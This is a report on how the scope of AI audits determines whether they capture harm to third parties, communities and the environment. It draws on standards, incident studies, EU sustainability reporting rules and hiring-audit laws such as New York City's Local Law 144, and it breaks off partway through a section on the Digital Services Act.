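# The scope of AI audits: measuring harm to third parties, communities and the environment

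## What an AI audit is and what its scope covers

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. It ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies, regulators, researchers and journalists all carry out audits. In one of the best-known examples, recounted by Verma, Padh and Thelisson in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that the US justice system uses to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found systemic racial bias against defendants of colour, who had neither bought nor operated the software.

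Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, but a company usually orders a commissioned audit, pays for it and receives the result. Whether the audit covers harm to anyone else depends on its scope and on the meaning of several terms that people in the field use loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, noted that auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance are often used as synonyms. They are worth separating because outsiders can expect different things from each.

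### One hiring tool, four kinds of examination

In a hypothetical example, a software firm has developed a tool that reads job applications, scores them and passes the best to a recruiter. A retail chain uses the tool.

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, defines it as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them. An engineer who feeds the tool the same application twice and compares the scores has evaluated it, even if nobody decided beforehand what result would be good enough. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the developer's claim that the tool ignores applicants' names.

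An audit needs a criterion. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. In the hiring case, the criterion might be a rule that women's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of men's. The evidence is the log of who applied and who got through. The auditor compares the log with the rule to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity, and all the findings together support a conclusion. Laws, contracts, industry standards and the company's own policies can all serve as criteria. Without a criterion, an auditor can describe what the tool does to applicants but has no basis for concluding that the chain fell short.

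An impact assessment examines a system's consequences and need not end in a pass or a fail. The relevant standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society. Before launch, the retail chain might ask how the tool will affect applicants with a gap in their employment, or what will happen if managers treat the score as final. The resulting document can describe a serious harm without finding that anyone broke a rule. An auditor may later check that the chain wrote such a document, but this is a much weaker test than checking whether the predicted effects occurred.

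*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses "assurance" as an umbrella term for audits, impact assessments, certification and other ways of giving evidence that a system is legal, ethical and technically robust. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes a similar description from the British government, which refers to ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Assurance can also mean the confidence that an examination produces. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of this confidence, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception. An audit gives less assurance if the software firm hands over a summary of selection rates than if the auditor extracts the logs directly, even when the figures agree.

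An auditor can be very confident in the answer to a very narrow question. Bogen accordingly treats the scope of an inquiry and the independence of the examiner as separate dimensions, though Brundage and colleagues link them somewhat, since their higher levels also cover more of the company.

### Two meanings of "third party"

Auditors call an audit first-, second- or third-party depending on the auditor's relation to the audited organisation. In ISO's terms, a first-party audit is internal, a second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, and a third-party audit is done by an independent body or a regulator. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses "third-party" in this sense in its title.

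"Third party" can mean an independent auditor or, in discussions of harm, an outsider who gets hurt. Brundage and colleagues use both senses in one summary. They call for "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' claims, and later list errors "harming the user, their property, or third parties" among the risks to examine. An independent auditor may have a contract and access to confidential records, while an injured outsider typically has neither.

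From here on, this report uses "third party" only in the second sense. An affected third party is a person, group or organisation that a system affects but that is neither the client nor a user of the system. The report calls an auditor from outside the audited company an independent auditor.

### Who stands where

The hiring example has room for all the parties that matter.

| Party | Role | In the hiring example |
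|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains a model or substantially extends it | The software firm |
| Deployer | Puts the system to work, whether or not it built it | The retail chain |
| Client | Undergoes the audit, and usually chooses and pays the auditor | Either company |
| Auditor | Gathers evidence and draws the conclusion | An audit firm |
| User | Operates the system | The recruiter |
| Person subject to a decision | Gains or loses by what the system's output helps decide | The applicant |
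| Bystander | Feels an effect without using the system or being judged by it | A referee whose details the tool stores |
| Community | Feels an effect as a group | A town where the chain is the main employer |
| Environment | Land, air, water and living things | The river that cools the servers |

ISO distinguishes the audit client, who requests the audit, from the auditee, who undergoes it. A regulator or a customer can be the client without being the auditee. In commercial AI audits, one company commonly fills both roles, so "client" can refer to both here.

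A rejected applicant is an affected third party rather than a user of the hiring tool, even if the screening takes the form of a conversation with a chatbot. The recruiter operates the tool for the chain's purposes, while the applicant only supplies the input and usually cannot choose another tool. An applicant who wrote the application with a different chatbot would be a user of that chatbot but still a third party to the hiring tool.

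A deepfake is a realistic fake image or recording of a real person. The user does the damage, and the person depicted may never have heard of the image generator. Brundage and colleagues classify non-consensual intimate imagery as intentional misuse, a category that describes how the harm comes about. An auditor who works from a list of such categories can test the generator's safeguards thoroughly without counting the people depicted.

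A third party can be an organisation, such as a fiction magazine that receives thousands of machine-written stories. The people who submit them are users, perhaps of several competing chatbots, and the magazine is a third party to all of those chatbots. No single submission does the magazine noticeable damage, but together they take up editors' time and make human writers wait longer for their work to be read.

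A data centre can affect a nearby household through noise or pressure on the local supply of water and power, even if no one there encounters any AI output. Someone in the household may well subscribe to the chatbot that runs in the data centre, which makes that person a user for some purposes. It is sensible to ask whether a harm reaches them as a user or as a neighbour. If their well runs low, they are harmed as a neighbour, because the same would happen without the subscription.

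The environment does not fit the definition of a third party well, because a river, for example, is not a person, group or organisation. Environmental damage needs its own heading, whether or not it harms people nearby.

### Harm, risk and impact

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, define harm as damage that third parties suffer, in body, mind or some other way, when someone uses a system. They sort it into nine types:

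- loss of autonomy
- physical harm
- psychological harm
- reputational harm
- financial and business harm
- harm to human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural harm
- political and economic harm
- environmental harm

Their "third parties" include some users, such as teenagers addicted to social media. The definition is also too narrow to cover some of its own examples, because artists whose work a developer takes as training material are harmed before anyone uses the model. A better definition of harm for audits is any damage to people, organisations or the environment that results from building or running a system.

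The taxonomy draws on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. The people who classify an incident mark each harm as actual if published accounts state that it happened, and as potential if the accounts suggest it is reasonably likely. The rule is workable, but it makes a harm's status depend on somebody having reported it.

Risk concerns what may happen. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and notes that people often express it as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood. The chance that the tool will wrongly reject applicants next month is a risk, while an applicant it wrongly rejected last week has already suffered a harm. An auditor who checks only whether the chain has procedures for managing the risk may find them all in place without learning about the applicants already harmed.

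Impact is the widest of the three words because it includes benefits. ISO/IEC describes impact as affecting individuals, groups and society "both positively and negatively". The hiring tool's impacts therefore include faster replies to every applicant as well as the wrongful rejection.

### Five choices that fix the scope

ISO defines the scope of an audit as its "extent and boundaries". A statement of scope generally describes locations, functions, organisational units, activities and processes, as well as the period covered. Everything on that list except the period concerns the audited organisation, so a company could fill in each item correctly without saying which harms the audit covers or who might suffer them. For an AI audit, it helps to state explicitly which system, kinds of harm, people, stages of production and period it covers.

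Each can reverse the conclusion about the hiring tool. Suppose that between January and June the tool scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and passes 450 of the women and 500 of the men. The selection rates are 45% and 50%. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.90, a figure known as the adverse impact ratio. The criterion asks for at least 0.80, so the tool passes. (All the numbers are invented.)

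Now suppose the system also includes an older filter, which discards applications with employment gaps before the tool scores the rest. The filter removed 250 women and 50 men. Overall, 36% of the 1,250 women who applied got through, compared with 47.6% of the 1,050 men. The ratio drops to 0.76 and the hiring process fails, though the tool hasn't changed. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system.

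The kinds of harm in scope matter just as much. A tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.0 on the adverse impact ratio but would regularly reject excellent candidates. If the scope includes wrongful rejection, or the use of personal data without consent, the auditor may reach a negative conclusion about a tool with a perfect ratio. Bogen orders inquiries from open exploration, such as interviews with communities that a system might affect, to a fixed list of harms, then a single harm, and finally a single metric, such as the adverse impact ratio. Defined metrics can be very effective in prompting action, but Bogen warns that people settle on them too early and then overlook important concerns.

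Suppose that 200 of the women and 200 of the men are over fifty, and that the tool passes 50 of these women and 100 of these men. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is then 0.50 among older applicants. Among younger applicants, 400 of 800 women and 400 of 800 men pass, so the ratio is 1.00. The whole gap between the sexes falls on older women, which the overall ratio of 0.90 does not show.

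So far the audit has covered only the tool in operation. Suppose the developer's contractor paid workers less than the legal minimum to label the old applications used to train the tool. An auditor could not detect this from selection rates. An auditor whose scope included data labelling would find the breach, but only by applying a different criterion, in this case wage law. Extending an audit to earlier stages of production often requires a new criterion as well as new evidence.

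The period an audit covers can mislead in a less obvious way. In July the developer retrains the model, and from July to December the tool passes 380 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.76. An audit of the first half-year misses the change. An audit of the full year finds 830 of 2,000 women and 1,000 of 2,000 men, a ratio of 0.83, so the tool passes the audit even though its current version fails. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

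### A map of harms by level and stage

Two of these choices, people and stage of production, are the axes of a table that Thomas and colleagues use in arguing for broader assurance. A shortened version follows.

| | Resource extraction | Resource processing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Exploitative labour; data theft | Exploitative labour; data processing without consent | Manipulation of behaviour; physical injury; unfair surveillance |
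| Collective | Exploitation of indigenous or marginalised groups; loss of group privacy through data collection | Exploitation of the same groups; loss of group privacy through data processing | Discrimination against groups; exploitation of gig workers |
| Societal | Depleted resources; biodiversity loss; emissions from extraction | Emissions from model training; chemical waste; water use | Emissions from model use; wider inequality; weaker trust in institutions |

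"Resources" here include data as well as minerals, which is why data theft is listed alongside mining. An individual harm affects one person directly, as when a miner is injured at work. A collective harm affects people as members of a group, which may be small and informal, such as a group of workers or a local or indigenous community. A societal harm affects a large population that shares a territory, a political authority and a culture, as when the emissions from many training runs add up.

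The extraction column is the furthest from what most people picture as AI. Thomas and colleagues cite estimates that over 70% of the world's cobalt is mined in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and that more than 40,000 of the workers there are children. They concede that many such harms also occur in the supply chains of laptops and search engines. The figures therefore describe a supply chain that includes AI, but don't measure AI's share of it.

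The table is intended as a simple heuristic with overlapping categories, and some cases are hard to place in it. Water use appears only in the societal row, although a household beside a data centre may run short of water long before the wider society does. The subject of a deepfake belongs somewhere under individual harm at deployment. The magazine has no obvious row because all three levels describe people, not organisations. The adverse impact ratio covers only one entry, discrimination against groups at deployment, so an audit of the hiring tool that relies on it alone leaves the other eight cells unexamined.

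## Risk to the company and harm to others

A company's incentive to check for a harm depends largely on whether it will have to pay for it. The retail chain in the hiring example has a good reason to check its tool for sex discrimination, because rejected applicants can sue. It has less reason to ask what a contractor paid the people who labelled the training data, and almost none to examine how cooling the servers affects the river that supplies the water.

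### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as an example in 1920. The price of a factory's goods covers wages and coal but not the harm its smoke does to neighbours, so the owner has no financial reason to fit even a cheap filter. Economists say the owner internalises the cost when a tax, a court or lost sales make them pay it.

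Faivre and Cen give the example of electricity near data centres, where the harm is less obvious than with smoke. A utility has to plan for the power that data centres are expected to need. If they use less, the regulator may let the utility recover the shortfall from other customers, so a household's bill can rise even if it uses no more power. AEP Ohio, a utility, told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's utilities commission requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Critics see flaws in the rule, but it makes the company pay part of the cost that would otherwise fall on its neighbours. Without the rule, an auditor who read only the company's accounts would miss that cost.

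*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault to show how harm to customers differs from harm to outsiders. The fault could kill a driver or a pedestrian, but only the driver can respond to worries about the brakes by buying another make of car. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people like the pedestrian, unless something else makes the companies pay for that harm.

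### Two kinds of materiality

In corporate reporting, information is material if leaving it out could change a reader's decision. A matter has financial materiality if it could affect the company's finances. It has impact materiality if the company's activity affects people or the environment, whether or not this affects the company's finances.

A flood that threatens the chain's servers is only a financial matter, since the chain didn't cause it. Unfairly rejecting older women is both a financial matter and an impact on others, because it harms the applicants and exposes the chain to lawsuits. If the labelling contractor underpays its workers in a country where nobody enforces the wage law, and no customer ever hears of it, the workers are harmed but the chain faces no financial risk. An audit limited to financial materiality would cover the flood and the lawsuits but not the underpayment.

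European law requires large companies to report on both risks to themselves and harm to others, an approach known as double materiality. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive imposes this duty, and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what a report must contain. EFRAG, an association that advises the European Commission, drafts the standards. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general standard in the revised set, a company generally starts from its impacts. It must also look for financial risks unrelated to those impacts, such as physical risks. An impact may be financially material from the start or become so later, but it can also be material "exclusively from an impact perspective". If no standard covers a material impact, the company must describe it in its own terms. A company that sells an image generator might have to do this for harm to people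 depicted in deepfakes.

### What the reforms left of the duty

In February 2025 the Commission announced a programme to simplify EU rules, including those on sustainability reporting. The requirement of double materiality remained, and a log of amendments from EFRAG (2025) describes its new wording as a clarification that doesn't change the substance. The programme instead reduced the number of companies that must report and how thoroughly they must investigate.

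The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, limits the duty to companies with a net turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees. According to the law firm Eubelius, the earlier rules covered listed companies, along with large companies that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, a turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. Another law firm, Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026), reports that more than 80% of the companies previously covered are now exempt. For companies based outside the EU, RegFollower lists thresholds of €450 million in EU turnover and €200 million in turnover for the EU subsidiary or branch.

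Legislators defended the new limits partly by arguing that the largest companies have the most consequential impacts. This argument is more convincing for steelworks than for software. A European AI developer with 900 employees and a turnover of €1 billion does not have to report, however many people its models affect.

Companies still in scope may search less thoroughly for impacts. ESRS 1 allows a "top-down" assessment, in which a company judges from its business model, sector and locations whether a topic is material, without examining each impact. It must look more closely only where the answer isn't evident. It may rely on information available without undue cost or effort, and it needn't search exhaustively. This saves a cement maker unnecessary work, because its emissions are well known. But a retail chain might conclude from its sector that its material topics are packaging and warehouse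 pay, and never examine its hiring software.

Other changes limit what companies have to disclose. In the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), the European Commission explains that companies need to report only substantiated human rights incidents and may omit information that would seriously prejudice their commercial position. Omnibus I also lets them omit trade secrets, and gives suppliers with up to 1,000 employees the right to refuse questions that go beyond a voluntary reporting standard. A small labelling contractor could use that right to withhold details of its pay, and the client could then report an estimate. The right applies only to questions asked for the sustainability report, so a client that investigates its suppliers for another reason can still ask.

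The revised standards contain over 60% fewer mandatory items of information, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026). XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that they entered into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years from January 2027. Companies may use them a year early.

An outside reviewer must still check each report, but only for limited assurance, which is less thorough than a full audit. Omnibus I dropped the plan for a stricter level, reasonable assurance, to spare companies the cost. Accountancy Europe (2026) gives July 2027 as the deadline for a common limited assurance standard. *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on drafts on 12 November 2026.

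Even at its widest, this regime has the reviewer check a company's report against the reporting standard, not audit its AI systems. ESRS 1 does not require any behaviour beyond reporting, so a company that describes a serious harm fully and accurately can pass the review.

### The case for relying on self-interest

A company might argue that it needs no separate duty to assess harm to outsiders. If its product hurts people, they sue, customers leave or the government regulates. All of these cost the company money, so a competent audit of its own risks would find the harm, whoever suffers it.

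This reply rests on an economic argument from Askell and colleagues. If companies and buyers knew exactly how much harm to expect from a product, and markets worked well, companies would spend as much on safety as society would want. Real markets fall short of this, but liability law and regulation can make up some of the difference. Drug companies are also in a hurry to reach the market, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that established industries already pay for more of the damage they do.

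They add two points in the argument's favour. Companies consist of people, many of whom care what their products do to others, so assuming that a company cares only about profit is something like a worst case. And a disaster that strikes a large part of the population will probably also hit the company or its customers, so the company won't see it as somebody else's problem, though it may still give it too little weight.

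Some harm to outsiders clearly also puts the developer at risk. Faivre and Cen cite *Andersen v. Stability*, in which artists allege that a developer copied their works without permission to train AI. Any competent review of the developer's legal risks would include this claim, whether or not the artists were customers.

### Where self-interest falls short

The artists know what happened to their work, can name a defendant and have found lawyers. Many other victims lack these advantages. Suppose an AI system causes a million people to lose €20 each, and that bringing a claim costs €2,000. The total harm is €20 million, but nobody sues because a claim costs far more than any one person lost. A group action may make suing affordable, but the claimants must still show which company caused the loss. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online sources, which is so diffuse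 that it may be difficult to hold any one company liable.

Customers may not press a company to prevent harm to strangers, because they would have to learn of the harm and care enough to change supplier. Bias in software like COMPAS is more likely to hurt defendants than the authority that buys it, and defendants cannot choose another supplier. Poverty, distance and ignorance of the cause also make it hard for people to put pressure on a company that harms them. An underpaid labeller abroad may have a valid claim but no way to bring it, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software did the initial screening.

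Regulation can fill some of these gaps, since a regulator can act for people who would never sue. But the regulator needs information about the harm, and Askell and colleagues point out that measuring a system's safety and social effects can be very hard even for those who understand its technical details. Relying on future regulation to bring a harm into an audit would also be circular if the regulator is waiting for audits to reveal that harm.

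Delay weakens the argument even where the victims will eventually win. Suppose a system does €10 million of damage that comes to light after 20 years, and the company discounts future costs at 8% a year. The damage is then worth about €2.1 million today (€10 million ÷ 1.08²⁰). If the company expects only a one-in-five chance of having to pay, its expected cost drops to about €430,000. A €1 million precaution that prevented the damage would be worth taking even at the discounted value, but the company would lose money on it. Future generations are the extreme case, because they cannot penalise a company that exists today.

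A company worth €1 billion cannot pay for €50 billion of damage, so its owners have little financial reason to prevent the last €49 billion. Askell and colleagues note that the damage may also exceed what an insurer can cover. Competition also discourages caution, because a developer that takes time over safety may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

An auditor of company risk looks for the company's financial exposure, which the company can reduce without reducing the harm to others. It can buy insurance, make a supplier promise to cover any damages, or settle confidentially with a few claimants. These are proper responses to a finding about financial risk, but they would not be proper responses to a finding that an AI tool wrongly rejects 200 people a month.

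A company's self-interest is therefore a fair guide to harm that is prompt and concentrated, if the victims can trace it to one company and afford to sue. How much of the harm from AI meets these conditions is partly an empirical question.

### Who suffers in reported incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They took the cases from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, keeping only those where a generative system was at fault. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure that contributed.

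They divided those harmed into interacting and non-interacting stakeholders. Interacting stakeholders deal with the system directly and intentionally: individual users, organisations that use it, and its developers or deployers. Non-interacting stakeholders are communities, society at large, and individuals and organisations other than the user. This division is close to the one between users and affected third parties, but not identical. An applicant who answers a hiring chatbot's questions would probably count as interacting, even though they are a third party to the chain's tool.

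Most of the incidents harmed non-interacting stakeholders. Harms to autonomy were the most common category and mostly involved impersonation. In all but one case, they affected people or organisations other than the user. Only reputational harms tended to affect interacting stakeholders. Li and colleagues counted incidents and types of stakeholder, not victims, so their result does not show what share of the people harmed had never used the system.

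Their count of failures shows how the harm came about. An incident can appear in more than one row.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most frequent types |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56); failure to meet users' expectations (36) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86); poor training data (25) |
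| Release | 9 | Use the developer had not foreseen (6) |

Malicious use, present in about 40% of the incidents, is a problem for the argument that self-interest leads companies to prevent harm. Customers normally press a company to make its product safe, but someone who wants to fake a colleague's voice or create a fake nude image of a classmate wants the product to enable the harm. Only courts, regulators, other customers or the company's own ethics can then press it to prevent that harm.

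In the same counts, false statements were the most frequent cause of harm to interacting stakeholders, and an auditor can look for them by questioning the model. For every non-interacting group, the most frequent cause was failures of use. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities mostly protects those who interact with it. They add that protecting others requires evaluating how people use the system, and that such evaluations will probably not be enough by themselves. Testing the model's output would not have protected several magazines that had to close their submissions pages because of machine-written stories.

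By contrast, an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, analysed 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting directly with the system. Most of the harms were also not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, because generative AI makes it easy to produce something that harms someone other than the user. A separate study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues supports them, since most of the harms it recorded did not affect the person using the generator.

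The explanation is plausible, but the two large studies differ in more than their subject. Velázquez and colleagues had language models sort the incidents, while Li and colleagues read them by hand. One of Li and colleagues' coding rules probably also raised the share of recorded harms that fell on outsiders. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. Harm to society would therefore tend to displace harm to a single user. When they couldn't tell whether anyone had suffered, they assumed the worst case. To learn how much of the disagreement is due to the technology, someone would have to apply the same rules to both collections of incidents.

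### What incident databases leave out

Both studies depend on someone noticing and reporting an event. The two databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC repository adds that it must be sudden. A fake video of a politician easily meets these definitions, but the slow decline of illustrators' incomes or a year of heavy water use doesn't, unless something happens on a particular day to draw attention to it.

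As a result, environmental harm barely appears. Li and colleagues found that resource demands caused only 3 of the 499 incidents. This figure is almost no guide to how much damage data centres do. Estimating that damage requires measurements of energy use, water use and emissions.

Some harms are also more likely to be reported than others. Deepfakes are probably over-reported because they make good news stories and the public understands them. Companies have little reason to publicise faults they find during design and testing, and employees and students who use AI against the rules tend to hide it. Harms are unlikely to be reported when the victims don't know about them, as when a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant.

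Better records could reveal more harm to users as well as to outsiders. Li and colleagues mention loss of critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation as harms that build up slowly and may fall mainly on users. If databases captured these, the balance of recorded harm could shift back towards users.

An auditor can still use such a database to see what has gone wrong and who was harmed. An auditor of an image generator who has read it should not test only whether users are satisfied. But the frequencies should not determine what to leave out of scope, because a harm with few recorded incidents may be rare, or it may be gradual or hidden.

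### What developers choose to evaluate

If self-interest led developers to consider harm to others, we would expect them to study it and publish at least some of their findings. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers publish about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them wholly from independent evaluators.

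The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. A report scored 0 for no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. For environmental impact and financial costs, the researchers adapted the scale to information about hardware and resource use. The scores measure how fully a developer reported an evaluation, not how sound it was, so a detailed account of a badly designed bias test could score 3.

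Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably reflects how the researchers found their material. They searched for independent papers on each topic, so the papers they found would normally cover it, while a developer's release report scored 0 on every topic it omitted. Even without the comparison, the developers' score shows that, on average, they gave these topics less than a vague mention.

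Independent evaluators can fill only part of this gap. They can test a model for bias by using it, but they can't learn from its answers who moderated the training data or what those people earned. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) covered this labour, and there was little independent work on it either. These workers belong to the same group as the labellers in the hiring example, who are among the people least likely to make the harm done to them expensive for the company.

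Environmental reporting has fallen. The average score was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, though there were only four. It was 0.5 a year later, rose to 0.79 at the end of 2024, and was 0.18 for the eleven models released in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developers, which makes it less likely that the fall is due only to less open companies entering the field. Developers used to publish these figures, so lack of a method cannot be the main reason they stopped.

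Ten interviews with people at commercial and non-profit developers suggest some reasons. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, "directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing on it for fear of looking bad. Sensitive content was the topic that developers covered most consistently and the one that interviewees connected with reputation. One said that corporate risk management already covers toxic output, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to a company's reputation.

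The sample of ten interviewees is small, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that it poorly represented smaller organisations and much of the world. Some interviewees also explained the gaps more innocently, saying that good methods don't exist for many social effects and take a lot of time to design. This is a fair explanation for privacy and moderation labour, where reporting has always been thin, but it doesn't explain the environmental figures. The interviews suggest that self-interest can work against disclosure there, because a company that expects an unwelcome number to damage its reputation can avoid the damage more cheaply by not publishing it than by reducing its emissions.

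## Which harms audit laws require auditors to examine

A law can require a company to examine harm to others when the company has no financial reason to do so. The main laws differ in which harms they name and what the auditor must judge. New York City's law names one harm to outsiders, unequal treatment of job applicants, and prescribes how to calculate it. American state laws on the most capable models address large-scale disasters, but they let each developer write its own safety commitments. Illinois is the only one of these states that requires an audit, and the auditor checks whether the developer kept its commitments.

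| Law | What someone examines | Criterion | Harms, and to whom | Who examines, and who picks them | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | A prescribed calculation, with no pass mark | Unequal selection of candidates by sex, race or ethnicity | Independent auditor; employer or software supplier picks | Summary of results |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Duties in the Act, including assessing and reducing risks | Harm to rights, elections, health and safety, for users and others | Independent auditor; platform picks | Audit report and risk assessment, with redactions |
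| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Some uses of high-risk systems | A list of matters to cover | Harm to the rights of affected people and groups | The deployer itself | A summary, for many public authorities |
| EU code for general-purpose models | The most capable models | The developer's own framework | Four named risks to the public, plus others the developer identifies | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Summaries, where needed |
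| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The developer's own framework | Mass casualties or very large property losses, for anyone | No audit required | Framework and transparency reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties in the Act, including keeping to the developer's own framework | As in California and New York | Independent auditor; developer picks | Summary and redacted report |
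| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls | State law | None named | Registered auditor; no audit required | Register of auditors, but not their reports |

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate of any group. The result is the adverse impact ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio.

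Suppose the retail chain's tool screens 1,400 applicants, with these invented results.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 240 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

The selection rate is 44.3% for all women and 49.4% for all men, a ratio of 0.90. It is 41.5% for all Black applicants and 49% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.85. Neither ratio looks alarming. There is good reason to require auditors to report rates for race and sex combined, because only those rates show how badly Black women fare.

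Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large gap near the top. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.82. But if an employer interviews only applicants who score above 90, and 10% of men and 4% of women do, women are only 0.4 times as likely as men to get an interview.

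The law sets no minimum ratio. The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The published figure might still help an applicant who sues under discrimination law.

The calculation also leaves out a good deal:

- It does not cover age or disability, so it would miss a tool that rejects older women.
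- It leaves out wrongful rejection, the use of applicants' data and the treatment of data labellers.
- The auditor may exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- An employer that has never used the tool may rely on results from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different.

### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that decides its recruiters don't rely on a tool's score that heavily doesn't have to publish anything. Outsiders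 can't distinguish this employer from one that ignores the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

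The New York State Comptroller's review of enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that weak enforcement is a problem as well as the narrow definition. The city department responsible for the law had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints, and received two in two years. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

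### Broad harms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act takes almost the opposite approach: it names many harms but prescribes no way to measure them. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of them to assess the systemic risks of its service, including risks from the algorithms that recommend content and select advertisements. The Act groups these risks as follows:

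- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being

The list includes harms to people who don't use a platform, but not harm to the environment. A fake nude image can harm the woman it depicts even if she has no account on the platform where it spreads, and a manipulated election affects people who never go online.

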